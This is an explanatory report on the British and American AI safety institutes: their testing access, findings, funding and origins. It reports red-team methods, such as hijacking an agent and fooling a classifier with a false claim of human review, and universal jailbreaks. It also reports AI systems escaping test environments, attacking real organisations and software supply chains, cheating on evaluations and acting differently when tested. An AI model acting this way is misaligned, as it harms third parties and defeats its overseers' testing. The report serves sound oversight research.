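In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that the companies wanted the institute to work faster. They asked how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, according to China Daily's account. People close to the companies also pointed out that no law obliged them to change or delay a product because of a test. The government replied that where it found risks, it would expect developers "to take any relevant action ahead of launching", according to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules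 for AI models*. Google DeepMind confirmed that it was working with the institute, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* quotes Hogarth's reply that the companies had agreed to testing before release and the institute was "putting that into practice".

By May the complaint was instead that the institute had too little access to models. Politico had reported that it could not get some models before their release, and the House of Commons science committee said that this, if true, would undermine the institute's mission. According to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, the committee asked the government to list the models the institute had tested before release, the changes developers had made as a result, any changes they had refused to make, and every company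 that had denied access. Computer Weekly asked the technology department whether it had tested all the promised models and got no response. The two complaints could both be valid, since a company that fears delay has a reason to send its model late or not at all.

That November, officials said the institute had tested 16 models in its first year. They told Hersey (*UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, 2024) that developers came forward because the institute was "world leading", and that legislation would make it easier to work with more of them. Of the 16, TIME counted at least three frontier models that the institute had tested before their launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute may have first tested most of the others after their release.

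### How access works

An institute usually starts by signing a memorandum with the developer. The American institute signed its first two in August 2024. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that neither is legally binding, and the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* states that it is not legally binding either.

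| Date | Parties | What the agreement provides |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | American institute with OpenAI and with Anthropic | Access to major new models before and after release, and research on risks and remedies |
| July 2025 | British government with OpenAI | Possible new sharing of technical information, and possible safety research with the British institute |
| December 2025 | British government and institute with Google DeepMind | Shared data and ideas, and joint publications |
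| May 2026 | American institute with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Evaluation before and after release, including in classified settings |

The American agreements directly cover testing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the first two, under which the institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. NIST's later *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the Commerce Department had renegotiated these partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities and that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations.

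The British memoranda deal less with testing, partly because the institute was already testing both companies' models. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) also covers the use of AI in science. Research under the memorandum begins with monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer and studying AI's effect on the economy, according to UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

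Once there is an agreement, the developer has to give the testers access to the model. British officials learned how little they could insist on in the summer of 2023, after Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give "early or priority access". According to TIME, his staff were still working out what the phrase meant. They asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone could use to run a copy. The companies refused because they feared other governments would demand the same, and officials dropped the request when they realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface.

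The model stayed on the company's computers, where its staff might watch the tests and adjust the model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies would keep no logs of the institute's tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers would not type in classified information. To find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, testers could ask about a harmless one that required the same skills. The American agreements of 2026 allow testing in classified environments, which may make such substitutes less necessary.

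The kind of access testers get matters as much as its timing. With only the public version of a model, they can't easily tell whether it lacks dangerous knowledge or is just refusing to share it. Developers therefore sometimes provide "helpful-only" versions, which lack some or all of the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes a range of versions, from unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on a less protected version and then refine it. Anthropic also shared the design of its safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and live scores from its classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for harmful content.

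OpenAI gave the British institute similar help. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers could read its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users, and OpenAI turned off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. Neither company lists model weights among what it shared.

The time available for testing varies. OpenAI worked with the British institute from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, meeting about once a week. Anthropic was in daily contact with the testers during critical periods. Both companies think long collaborations uncover more than a single test before launch.

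The institutes report their findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. In the United States, findings can also reach other agencies through a taskforce of national security experts that the institute convenes.

The public depends on the companies most for the publication of test results. TIME found that the British institute, citing security and intellectual property, often did not disclose its results or whether the developer had acted on them. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with the institutes. The American government's notice, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), confirmed that the tests had led to security improvements and referred readers to the companies' blogs for the details.

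### What developers did with the findings

Those blog posts contain the best-documented repairs. In July 2025 the American institute found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when they combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The testers had seen the product early, but they carried out the attack on the released version, so early access had not kept the flaws from reaching the public.

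The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to retrain its classifiers. Government testers also found that they could get past an early Anthropic classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. Anthropic patched that flaw, and it restructured its safeguards in response to a more sophisticated attack that disguised harmful conversations.

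These cases are good evidence that a body without legal powers can get a company to fix problems. But the companies chose which cases to publish, and the fixes probably cost them much less than delaying a launch would have. None of the published cases shows a developer holding back a model because an institute objected.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, covers 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and private evaluators. It identified 179 findings of significant risk in these reports. For 154 of the findings, or 86%, it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. The 154 may include flaws that companies fixed without saying so, but the public has little way of knowing. The figure also doesn't show whether companies responded more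 often to institutes than to academics, who often have no contact at the company.

Some of the most serious incidents happened before any release. *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 commentary by Holz in the journal Science, discusses a series of disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Research models at all three companies had escaped their intended test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but writes that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified it. An agreement to test models shortly before launch would not have helped much, because the models were already causing harm during development.

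### Whether such testing can be independent

Critics objected to voluntary access well before those incidents. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that companies could choose which evaluations to allow, and that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company struggled to get access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reported that outside evaluators across the field still relied on the goodwill of a few rich companies and sometimes had very little time to do the work. The paper warns that this leaves them open to capture, meaning they come to serve the industry they are supposed to check.

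Government institutes have some protection from this because taxpayers fund them, so they don't need developers' fees. But the British government also wants investment and technology from the developers, which gives ministers a reason to avoid embarrassing them. The government's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI covers possible investment in data centres and the use of OpenAI's technology in public services, as well as safety research. Tech Policy Press' *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech With New OpenAI Partnership* describes the memorandum as one of a series of deals with American companies, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic.

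"We want to preserve our relationships with labs," the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME. He said this pressure was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime".

Supporters of the arrangement reply that technical staff with no enforcement duties get in sooner and see more, because a company has less to fear from showing its weak points to a tester who can't fine it. The access that OpenAI and Anthropic gave in 2025 supports this, since it included lists of known weaknesses, which a company would hesitate to give a regulator. The institutes' staff also argue that governments need people who understand these systems before they can regulate them sensibly. Although they depend on companies' cooperation, the British and American institutes have made some bad news public, reporting that users could "routinely" get around the safeguards on a version of Claude.

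The reply is convincing for companies that want help finding flaws, but it doesn't address a company that stays away, or one that cooperates until a finding threatens a launch. The Belfer paper recommends borrowing from the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, where formal rules cover access and what a company must do about a problem. A law could require companies to give the institute access to their models and leave penalties to another body, though companies might then volunteer less.

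Britain has moved slowly in this direction. Along with its plan to give the institute a basis in law, the Labour government promised to consult on legislation for developers of the most powerful models, according to Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI*. But when an MP asked in October 2025 about making pre-deployment testing compulsory, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the institute worked "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested more than 30 models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains. But the company picks the auditor, and the requirement gives no government institute a right to test a model.

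### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier companies offered much deeper access, but to private evaluators. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual test comes too late, because a model can do damage while only the developer's staff are using it, and covers too little, because safety also depends on how well the company monitors the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo had an interest in the outcome, since it was working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, but the incidents Holz describes support its first point.

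More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted companies to admit several evaluators with different expertise, give them the same access as senior staff and protect them from retaliation. They also wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the company and to control what they write. Companies could ask for redactions, but only for a limited time and for reasons such as security or privacy. By these standards, the government institutes do well on ownership and funding but badly on openness.

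GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. The first assessments would cover how companies monitor and restrict the AI agents they use internally, and whether their models pursue the goals developers intend.

Others doubted that access would be enough. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the objection, and the article discusses how to make the results useful. An evaluator with an employee's login still needs a good test, enough time to run it, and the freedom to report the results. The British institute had already had trouble with the quality of tests. Irving told TIME that the science of evaluation was too weak to rule out all risks, and that some of the experiments needed for more confidence could only be done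 inside the companies. Better access would help with those experiments but would not by itself produce a reliable test. In October, Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight.

OpenAI signed its first agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised two months earlier.

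## What has the British institute found and built?

Until December 2025, the British institute shared its test results mostly with AI companies and the rest of government, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It did publish some, including results from its tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024. It has published far more since then and has often named the models.

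### Two years of test results

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from more than 30 AI systems. The institute tested them on tasks in hacking, chemistry, biology and software, usually running each task ten times. It compared the scores with those of human experts, or with estimates of how long an expert would need for the task.

In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of the hacking tasks suited to someone with one to three years' experience. Two years later they completed half. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could do any of the tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience. It also estimated the length of the longest task a model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take an expert. That length doubled roughly every eight months, and possibly faster, since eight months was an upper bound.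 By May 2026 the institute was reporting a doubling every few months.

In biology, the institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38%, and the best model scored about 60% higher, or roughly 61%. A model can answer questions well without helping anyone do anything dangerous, so the institute also ran an experiment in which non-experts wrote instructions for viral recovery, a laboratory procedure for producing live virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one in five of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have.

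Carrying out such a plan is harder than writing it. The institute reported that novices using an AI model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, but it did not publish the numbers.

It also tested whether models could copy themselves to other computers, using 11 simplified versions of the tasks this would require in the real world. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were better at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at installing a copy and keeping it running.

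Readers can't check much of this, because the institute did not name the models in its charts and withheld the details of its most dangerous tasks. It also warned that it might be underestimating the models' abilities, because it often could not retrain them and did not always build the best software around them.

A model could also hide what it can do. The institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for models planning to underperform and found none, though a few models recognized that they were being tested and acted differently. The search would miss a model that underperformed without writing about it. Models can also learn about where they are being tested. In April 2026 the institute put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sealed test environment. According to AISI, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed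 a timeline of some of the institute's research.

The UK government said it would use the report to inform policy decisions and guide its work with developers, but this statement is too general to check.

### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer then can't monitor users or withdraw the model, and users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. When a closed model gains a new hacking ability, defenders therefore have limited time to prepare before an open-weight model gains it too.

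In July 2026 the institute estimated how long open-weight models take to match closed models' cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for closed models with similar results. It measured the lag as the time between the release of each open-weight model and that of the closed model with similar results.

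The institute tested models in two ways. It gave them 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws in software, with five attempts at each. It also had each model try ten times to carry out a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
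| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step attack | Did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 was 7 months older |

The institute summed this up as a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models of January to September 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 but understates the gap for V4-Pro, which did worse on the long attack than a seven-month-old closed model that was not among the best at hacking. The older figure comes from internal tests that the institute has not published, so outsiders can't check how much the gap has narrowed.

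The method measures only gaps that an open-weight model has already closed. In April 2026 the institute saw some of the largest jumps since it began testing, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and neither Chinese model matched them. If open-weight models take a year to match those two models, the 4-to-7-month figure will have been a poor guide for defenders. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model got stuck, the institute could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not keep a long plan going.

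A model given more tokens (the units of text it processes) can often solve more tasks, so a tight token limit could distort the comparison. The institute repeated the short tests with 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million per attempt, and with all 96 of its tasks, and found the same matches.

The cost of an attack may worry defenders as much as the gap. At list prices, one run of the long attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

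### Testing the models of 2026

The institute had already tested closed models on the 32-step attack. It had also reported that models still struggled with attacks of this kind. Four months after that report, in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack. PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt development of the most powerful AI, cited the result as evidence of danger. The institute said that GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of its long simulations.

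These results can understate or overstate what a model can do. In mid-2026 the institute showed that the limits testers usually put on computing power change how capable a model looks and how fast frontier models appear to improve. A low score may therefore mean only that the test ended too soon. In July it reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that reaches the answer in a way the testers did not intend may get credit for a skill it doesn't have.

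During one of the institute's own routine cyber tests, AI agents then took what it called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute published an incident report in the summer or early autumn. In October it published a further study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's systems depend on. It also described new security measures and the work still to do on them.

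The accident was embarrassing for a body that advises companies on safe testing. It also gave the institute evidence about how a model behaves outside a simulation, which a planned test could not have provided. On 28 September the institute reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulations let researchers compare models safely, but they can't show how often models would make such attacks in ordinary use.

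The institute also tests models for misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against the intentions of developers or users. In 2025 it ran such tests on three Anthropic models, including an unreleased version of Opus 4.5. By April 2026 it was testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

### How long safeguards hold

The institute's staff test safeguards by posing as attackers. They look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many different harmful requests. By December 2025 they had found one for every system they had tested.

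AISI also timed how long it took to get two leading systems, released six months apart, to help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in ten minutes with a publicly known trick. Breaking the second's took more than seven hours and a new technique, about 40 times the effort.

This is good evidence that a company can make attacks much harder, and the institute credits extra layers of protection, such as programs that monitor conversations as they happen. But the comparison covers only two systems, in one of the best-defended areas. The institute found that simple, widely available techniques worked on other recent systems, and that the same model was often much easier to break on subjects other than biology. A successful jailbreak also doesn't prove that the answers are correct or that a novice could use them.

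The institute found almost no sign that more capable models resist attacks better without extra protection. In data from a public hacking competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

These protections don't help much with open-weight models, since users can switch off the monitoring. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI published a test of this approach on open-weight models of proteins. Filtering worked and left other abilities largely intact, but further training could sometimes undo it, so a determined user with the right data might restore what the developer had left out.

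### Political persuasion

In December 2025 the journal Science published the institute's experiments on whether chatbots can change people's political views. Participants gave their opinion on an issue before and after discussing it with a model. The researchers gave open-source models of different sizes the same additional training to isolate the effect of size. They also tested closed models from leading companies.

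AISI found that larger models were more persuasive, but that training a model to persuade made more difference than making it larger. With such training, a small model that anyone can download could rival a much larger one. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. This instruction also made the models' claims less accurate, and accuracy fell most in the most persuasive models.

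The experiments measure the effect of talking to a chatbot about politics. They can't show how many people would start such a conversation, or how much it would matter beside everything else voters hear. A separate study by the institute partly addresses these questions. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, which the institute equates to 13% of eligible voters. In randomised trials, people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the internet, and false beliefs fell by almost the same amount in both groups.

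The two studies are compatible. The first included models that researchers had trained or instructed to persuade, while people in the second were looking for information. The institute notes that other researchers have found a larger effect on misinformation.

### Software and grants

Other evaluators can use much of what the institute built for its own tests. In spring 2024 it released Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Testers use it to give a model tasks, provide tools such as a web browser, record each step and score the answers, sometimes with a second model. Two teams testing the same model without shared software may get different scores because they set up the test differently.

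The institute later added dozens of ready-made evaluations, secure environments for testing agents, and tools for searching long transcripts. In June 2026 it released more of its internal software as an "engineering playbook".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several other national institutes use Inspect, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. They think it could become the standard tool for public bodies and companies, but only with continued government support. Widespread use means that a fault in the software could affect many organisations' results at once, but anyone can inspect the code, which is easier than checking each evaluator's private system.

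The institute also funds research elsewhere. In October 2024 it invited applications for grants of up to £200,000 to study how AI affects the systems society depends on. It chose 20 projects in April 2025, so the awards total at most £4 million. A larger programme, the Alignment Project, funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. It awarded its first 60 grants in February 2026, when new partners brought its total funding to £27 million, only part of which comes from the institute.

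It is too early to judge what most of this research has achieved. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute should avoid becoming a research funder, because it has few technical staff and other bodies can give grants. But a funder that tests unreleased models probably knows better than most which problems are urgent.

### Staff and money

AISI's team started with one frontier AI researcher and took on 23 more between October 2023 and February 2024. Its *Fourth progress report* put the technical team at more than 30 in May 2024. By October 2026, AISI said on its website that it had over 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

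The institute's funding is harder to track, because ministers have announced it in lump sums that cover different things. The taskforce's £100 million came first, then Sunak's conditional promise of steady funding to the end of the decade. On 23 October 2026, five days before the annual Budget, the government announced an extra £120 million for the institute, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in Hürriyet Daily News. The government also promised £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats.

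The extra £120 million is more than the taskforce had to start with, but it shouldn't be read as an annual budget. The £500 million in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) shouldn't be read as one either, and it covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as tests of frontier AI.

### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that despite the new name it would not stop working on the danger of people losing control of AI. He wrote to Parliament that the risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

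AI Now, an American research group critical of the technology industry, objected to the British institute's new partnership with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory. It saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security, where flaws in the models could themselves be a threat. The British institute's leaders presented the change more favourably. Beaumont (2025), the director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's mission had "sharpened and accelerated" that year.

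The institute's published work has changed less than its new name suggests. It added research on crime, including fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Research on loss of control continued and probably grew, with tests of self-replication, grants for alignment and a series of papers on supervising AI agents. The institute also kept publishing on subjects with little connection to security in the usual sense, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, models that flatter their users, and productivity at work.

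Work on bias is the clearest loss, but it was never a large part of the institute's published research, and none of its blog posts before February 2025 was mainly about bias. The change may have affected plans the institute had not yet announced, and it left other public bodies to decide whether to do work on bias.

### The letter of November 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the institute's leaders were warning about loss of control more openly than at any time under its old name. On 29 November its directors wrote a four-page letter to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. At Burnham's request they published it the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

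Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, which means building more capable AI with no human involvement. They believed, again with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

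*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on the hearing and credited the letter with the claim that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The directors' wording was more cautious, and the transcript shows that Burnham made this claim himself, between two quotations.

The letter is a judgement about the future that no test can confirm. The institute had told readers not to treat its trends report as a forecast. But the directors had relevant work to draw on. In May 2026 the institute had published a study of how supervision of AI systems could weaken as the systems improve, and in July it had described its attempts to get past the monitors that companies use on their own models.

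Burnham responded with a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and plans for an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He wants AI to serve the public, remain under human control and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He also wants developers to report risks and incidents quickly, and independent experts to check their work. The Prime Minister's Office gave the institute the job of publishing proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and offered its expertise to other countries.

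The letter was only one of several causes. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he told the MPs that he was also acting on conversations with the companies and other leaders. Less than two weeks before the hearing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had called for independent checks and compulsory incident reporting. But the letter gave Burnham an official assessment he could publish, which an adviser's private warning would not have done.

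### What others would have found anyway

The study of open-weight models is probably the easiest to replace, since anyone can download the models. The American institute, then called CAISI, tested the same two. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but behind the American frontier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind, though across a broader range of abilities than hacking. The non-profit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology. The British work added detail on long attacks and on cost, but other testers would have discovered that open-weight models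 were close behind.

Others could also have done parts of the trends report. Its method of measuring progress by task length came from METR, an American non-profit that does similar work on software. University researchers could have run the persuasion experiments if someone had paid for them. Companies test their own models for dangerous knowledge and hire outsiders to attack their safeguards.

AI companies have less reason than the institute to compare themselves with competitors or to publish an unflattering result. To find universal jailbreaks in every system it tested and to time attacks on safeguards, the institute needed access to several companies' products and permission to attack them. Private evaluators can get such permission too, but many rely on the companies' goodwill. The experiments with novices were also expensive and had no obvious customer except a government.

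Without the institute, Britain would also have fewer people in government who can assess what the companies tell it. The Commons committee called the institute's work "invaluable", although it had struggled to get a meeting. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it then was, wrote to de Zoete in September that it had waited almost two months for a reply to its request. Ministers can use the institute's private advice, but MPs and the public can judge only what it publishes.

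The institute's work on new models is the hardest part of its work to replace, and also the part that depends most on other people's consent. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. The institute regained access after 17 days.

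## Would the American institute have existed without the summit, and what became of it?

The United States would probably have had government staff writing tests for frontier AI by the summer of 2024 even if Britain had not held a summit. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that assigned this work to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and set a deadline for it. The summit most clearly influenced when the administration announced the institute, and perhaps also its name.

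### The order, the speech and the summit

| Date in 2023 | American side | British side |
|---|---|---|
| June | Vice President Kamala Harris asks for a timeline for the order | Sunak announces the summit |
| July | Biden announces voluntary safety promises by leading AI companies | Hogarth is recruiting for the taskforce |
| 26 October | The White House says Harris will give a speech in London on 1 November | Sunak announces the British institute |
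| 30 October | Biden signs the order | The taskforce publishes its second progress report |
| 1 November | Harris announces the American institute in London | The summit opens |
| 2 November | Harris attends the summit | Britain launches its institute |

The order, published as the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave NIST 270 days to extend its guides to managing AI risks and writing secure software so that they covered generative AI. In the same period, NIST had to start work on benchmarks for dangerous abilities, especially in cyberattacks and biology, and write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The passages that set these tasks assign them to the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, and do not mention an institute.

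The same order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, security and red-team test results. Once NIST had written its guidelines, they would have to report how their models performed in tests based on those guidelines. Britain's institute had no similar legal requirement tied to its work.

Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, told an audience at the American embassy that she and Biden had "established" the institute, but it had no director until February 2024. The Department of Commerce (2023) said the institute would support the duties the order had given the department, and noted that the announcement coincided with the summit.

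Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, also traced the institute to the order, which she called part of its "origin story" in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). Kelly had been one of the main people behind the order at the White House, so she had a reason to stress it, but the institute's early work supports her account. On 26 July 2024, the order's 270-day deadline, the institute released the final guidance on generative AI and secure software that the order had asked for. It also released a draft guide for developers on preventing misuse, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, which fits another of the order's requests. NIST would have had to produce most of this for the White House even without an institute.

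Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025, describes a second origin in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025). He writes that the administration had already negotiated with leading companies in 2023 for access to test their newest models before release, and that it created the institute mainly to design and run those tests. Reich took no part in the negotiations. If his account is right, the administration needed a team of testers some months before Bletchley.

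### Whether Washington timed it for London

The best evidence about the timing comes from an unnamed British official in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). The official said the Americans had told Britain months earlier that they planned to open an institute, and had intended to announce it during the summit. Both governments were trying to play down a quarrel at the time, but a British official had little reason to invent an early American plan, since it makes Britain's institute look less original.

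The quarrel was over whether the Americans had upstaged their hosts. Harris spoke in London, away from Bletchley, on the summit's first day. Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023) reported that she had also invited research groups to a private event that day, and that some delegates might leave the summit early as a result. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the United States "definitely cut across the summit". Stickings (2023), in The National, described the American institute as an imitation of the one Sunak had announced the week before.

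If the British official was right about the dates, the Americans did not get the idea from Sunak's announcement, though they may have been watching the British taskforce since the spring. The charge of upstaging is more plausible. It also supports the view that the summit set the date, because an administration that wanted to draw attention away from the summit had to make its announcement during it.

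The origin of the name is less clear. Sunak used "AI Safety Institute" in public on 26 October, and Harris used it six days later. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) on her visit refers to the "US AISI" and the "UK AISI" as a pair. Officials had discussed their plans for months and may have agreed on matching names, which either side could have suggested.

Bletchley seems to have had less influence on the institute's mandate. According to the fact sheet, the institute would test for dangerous capabilities but also write guidance for regulators on discrimination by algorithms, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content. Harris wanted "AI safety" to include harms such as an elderly man losing his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, which were not the summit's main subject. The institute's work soon narrowed. By July 2024 Kelly was describing its focus as frontier models, and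 Reich says its tests mostly concerned national security.

CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* called the launch of the two institutes one of the summit's major tangible outcomes. The American institute's launch can fairly be called an outcome of the summit, but its work cannot, because Biden had already ordered that work.

The summit may have sped up the order too. The Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024) reprints a Politico article from the day of the speech, in which officials say Harris did not like to arrive on foreign trips "empty handed". She pressed colleagues to make sure she would have announcements to make and a finished order to show.

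Even if the summit only brought the institute's start forward by a few months, that could have mattered a great deal, because the United States was to elect a president in November 2024. Reich was roughly the fifth person to join, in April, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed their testing agreements in August. If this had happened nine months later, Donald Trump would have taken office with only a few new staff in place and no company agreements, and might have let the project lapse instead of keeping it.

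### A small budget and no law behind it

Congress had neither authorised nor funded the institute, according to Reich, so the Commerce Department paid for it with what he called "couch change" from its existing budget. Stanford lent Reich to the government for free. A consortium of 280 companies, universities and other organisations gave the institute outside expertise, but this did not make up for its lack of staff.

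Congress later set aside up to $10 million for the institute for the 2026 fiscal year, about as much as it had in 2024. In April 2026, members of the House of Representatives wrote a letter asking for NIST's AI work to be a priority in the next budget. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation posted it as *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The letter lists $10 million for the institute, $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole, which makes the institute's share of the agency's budget about half of one per cent.

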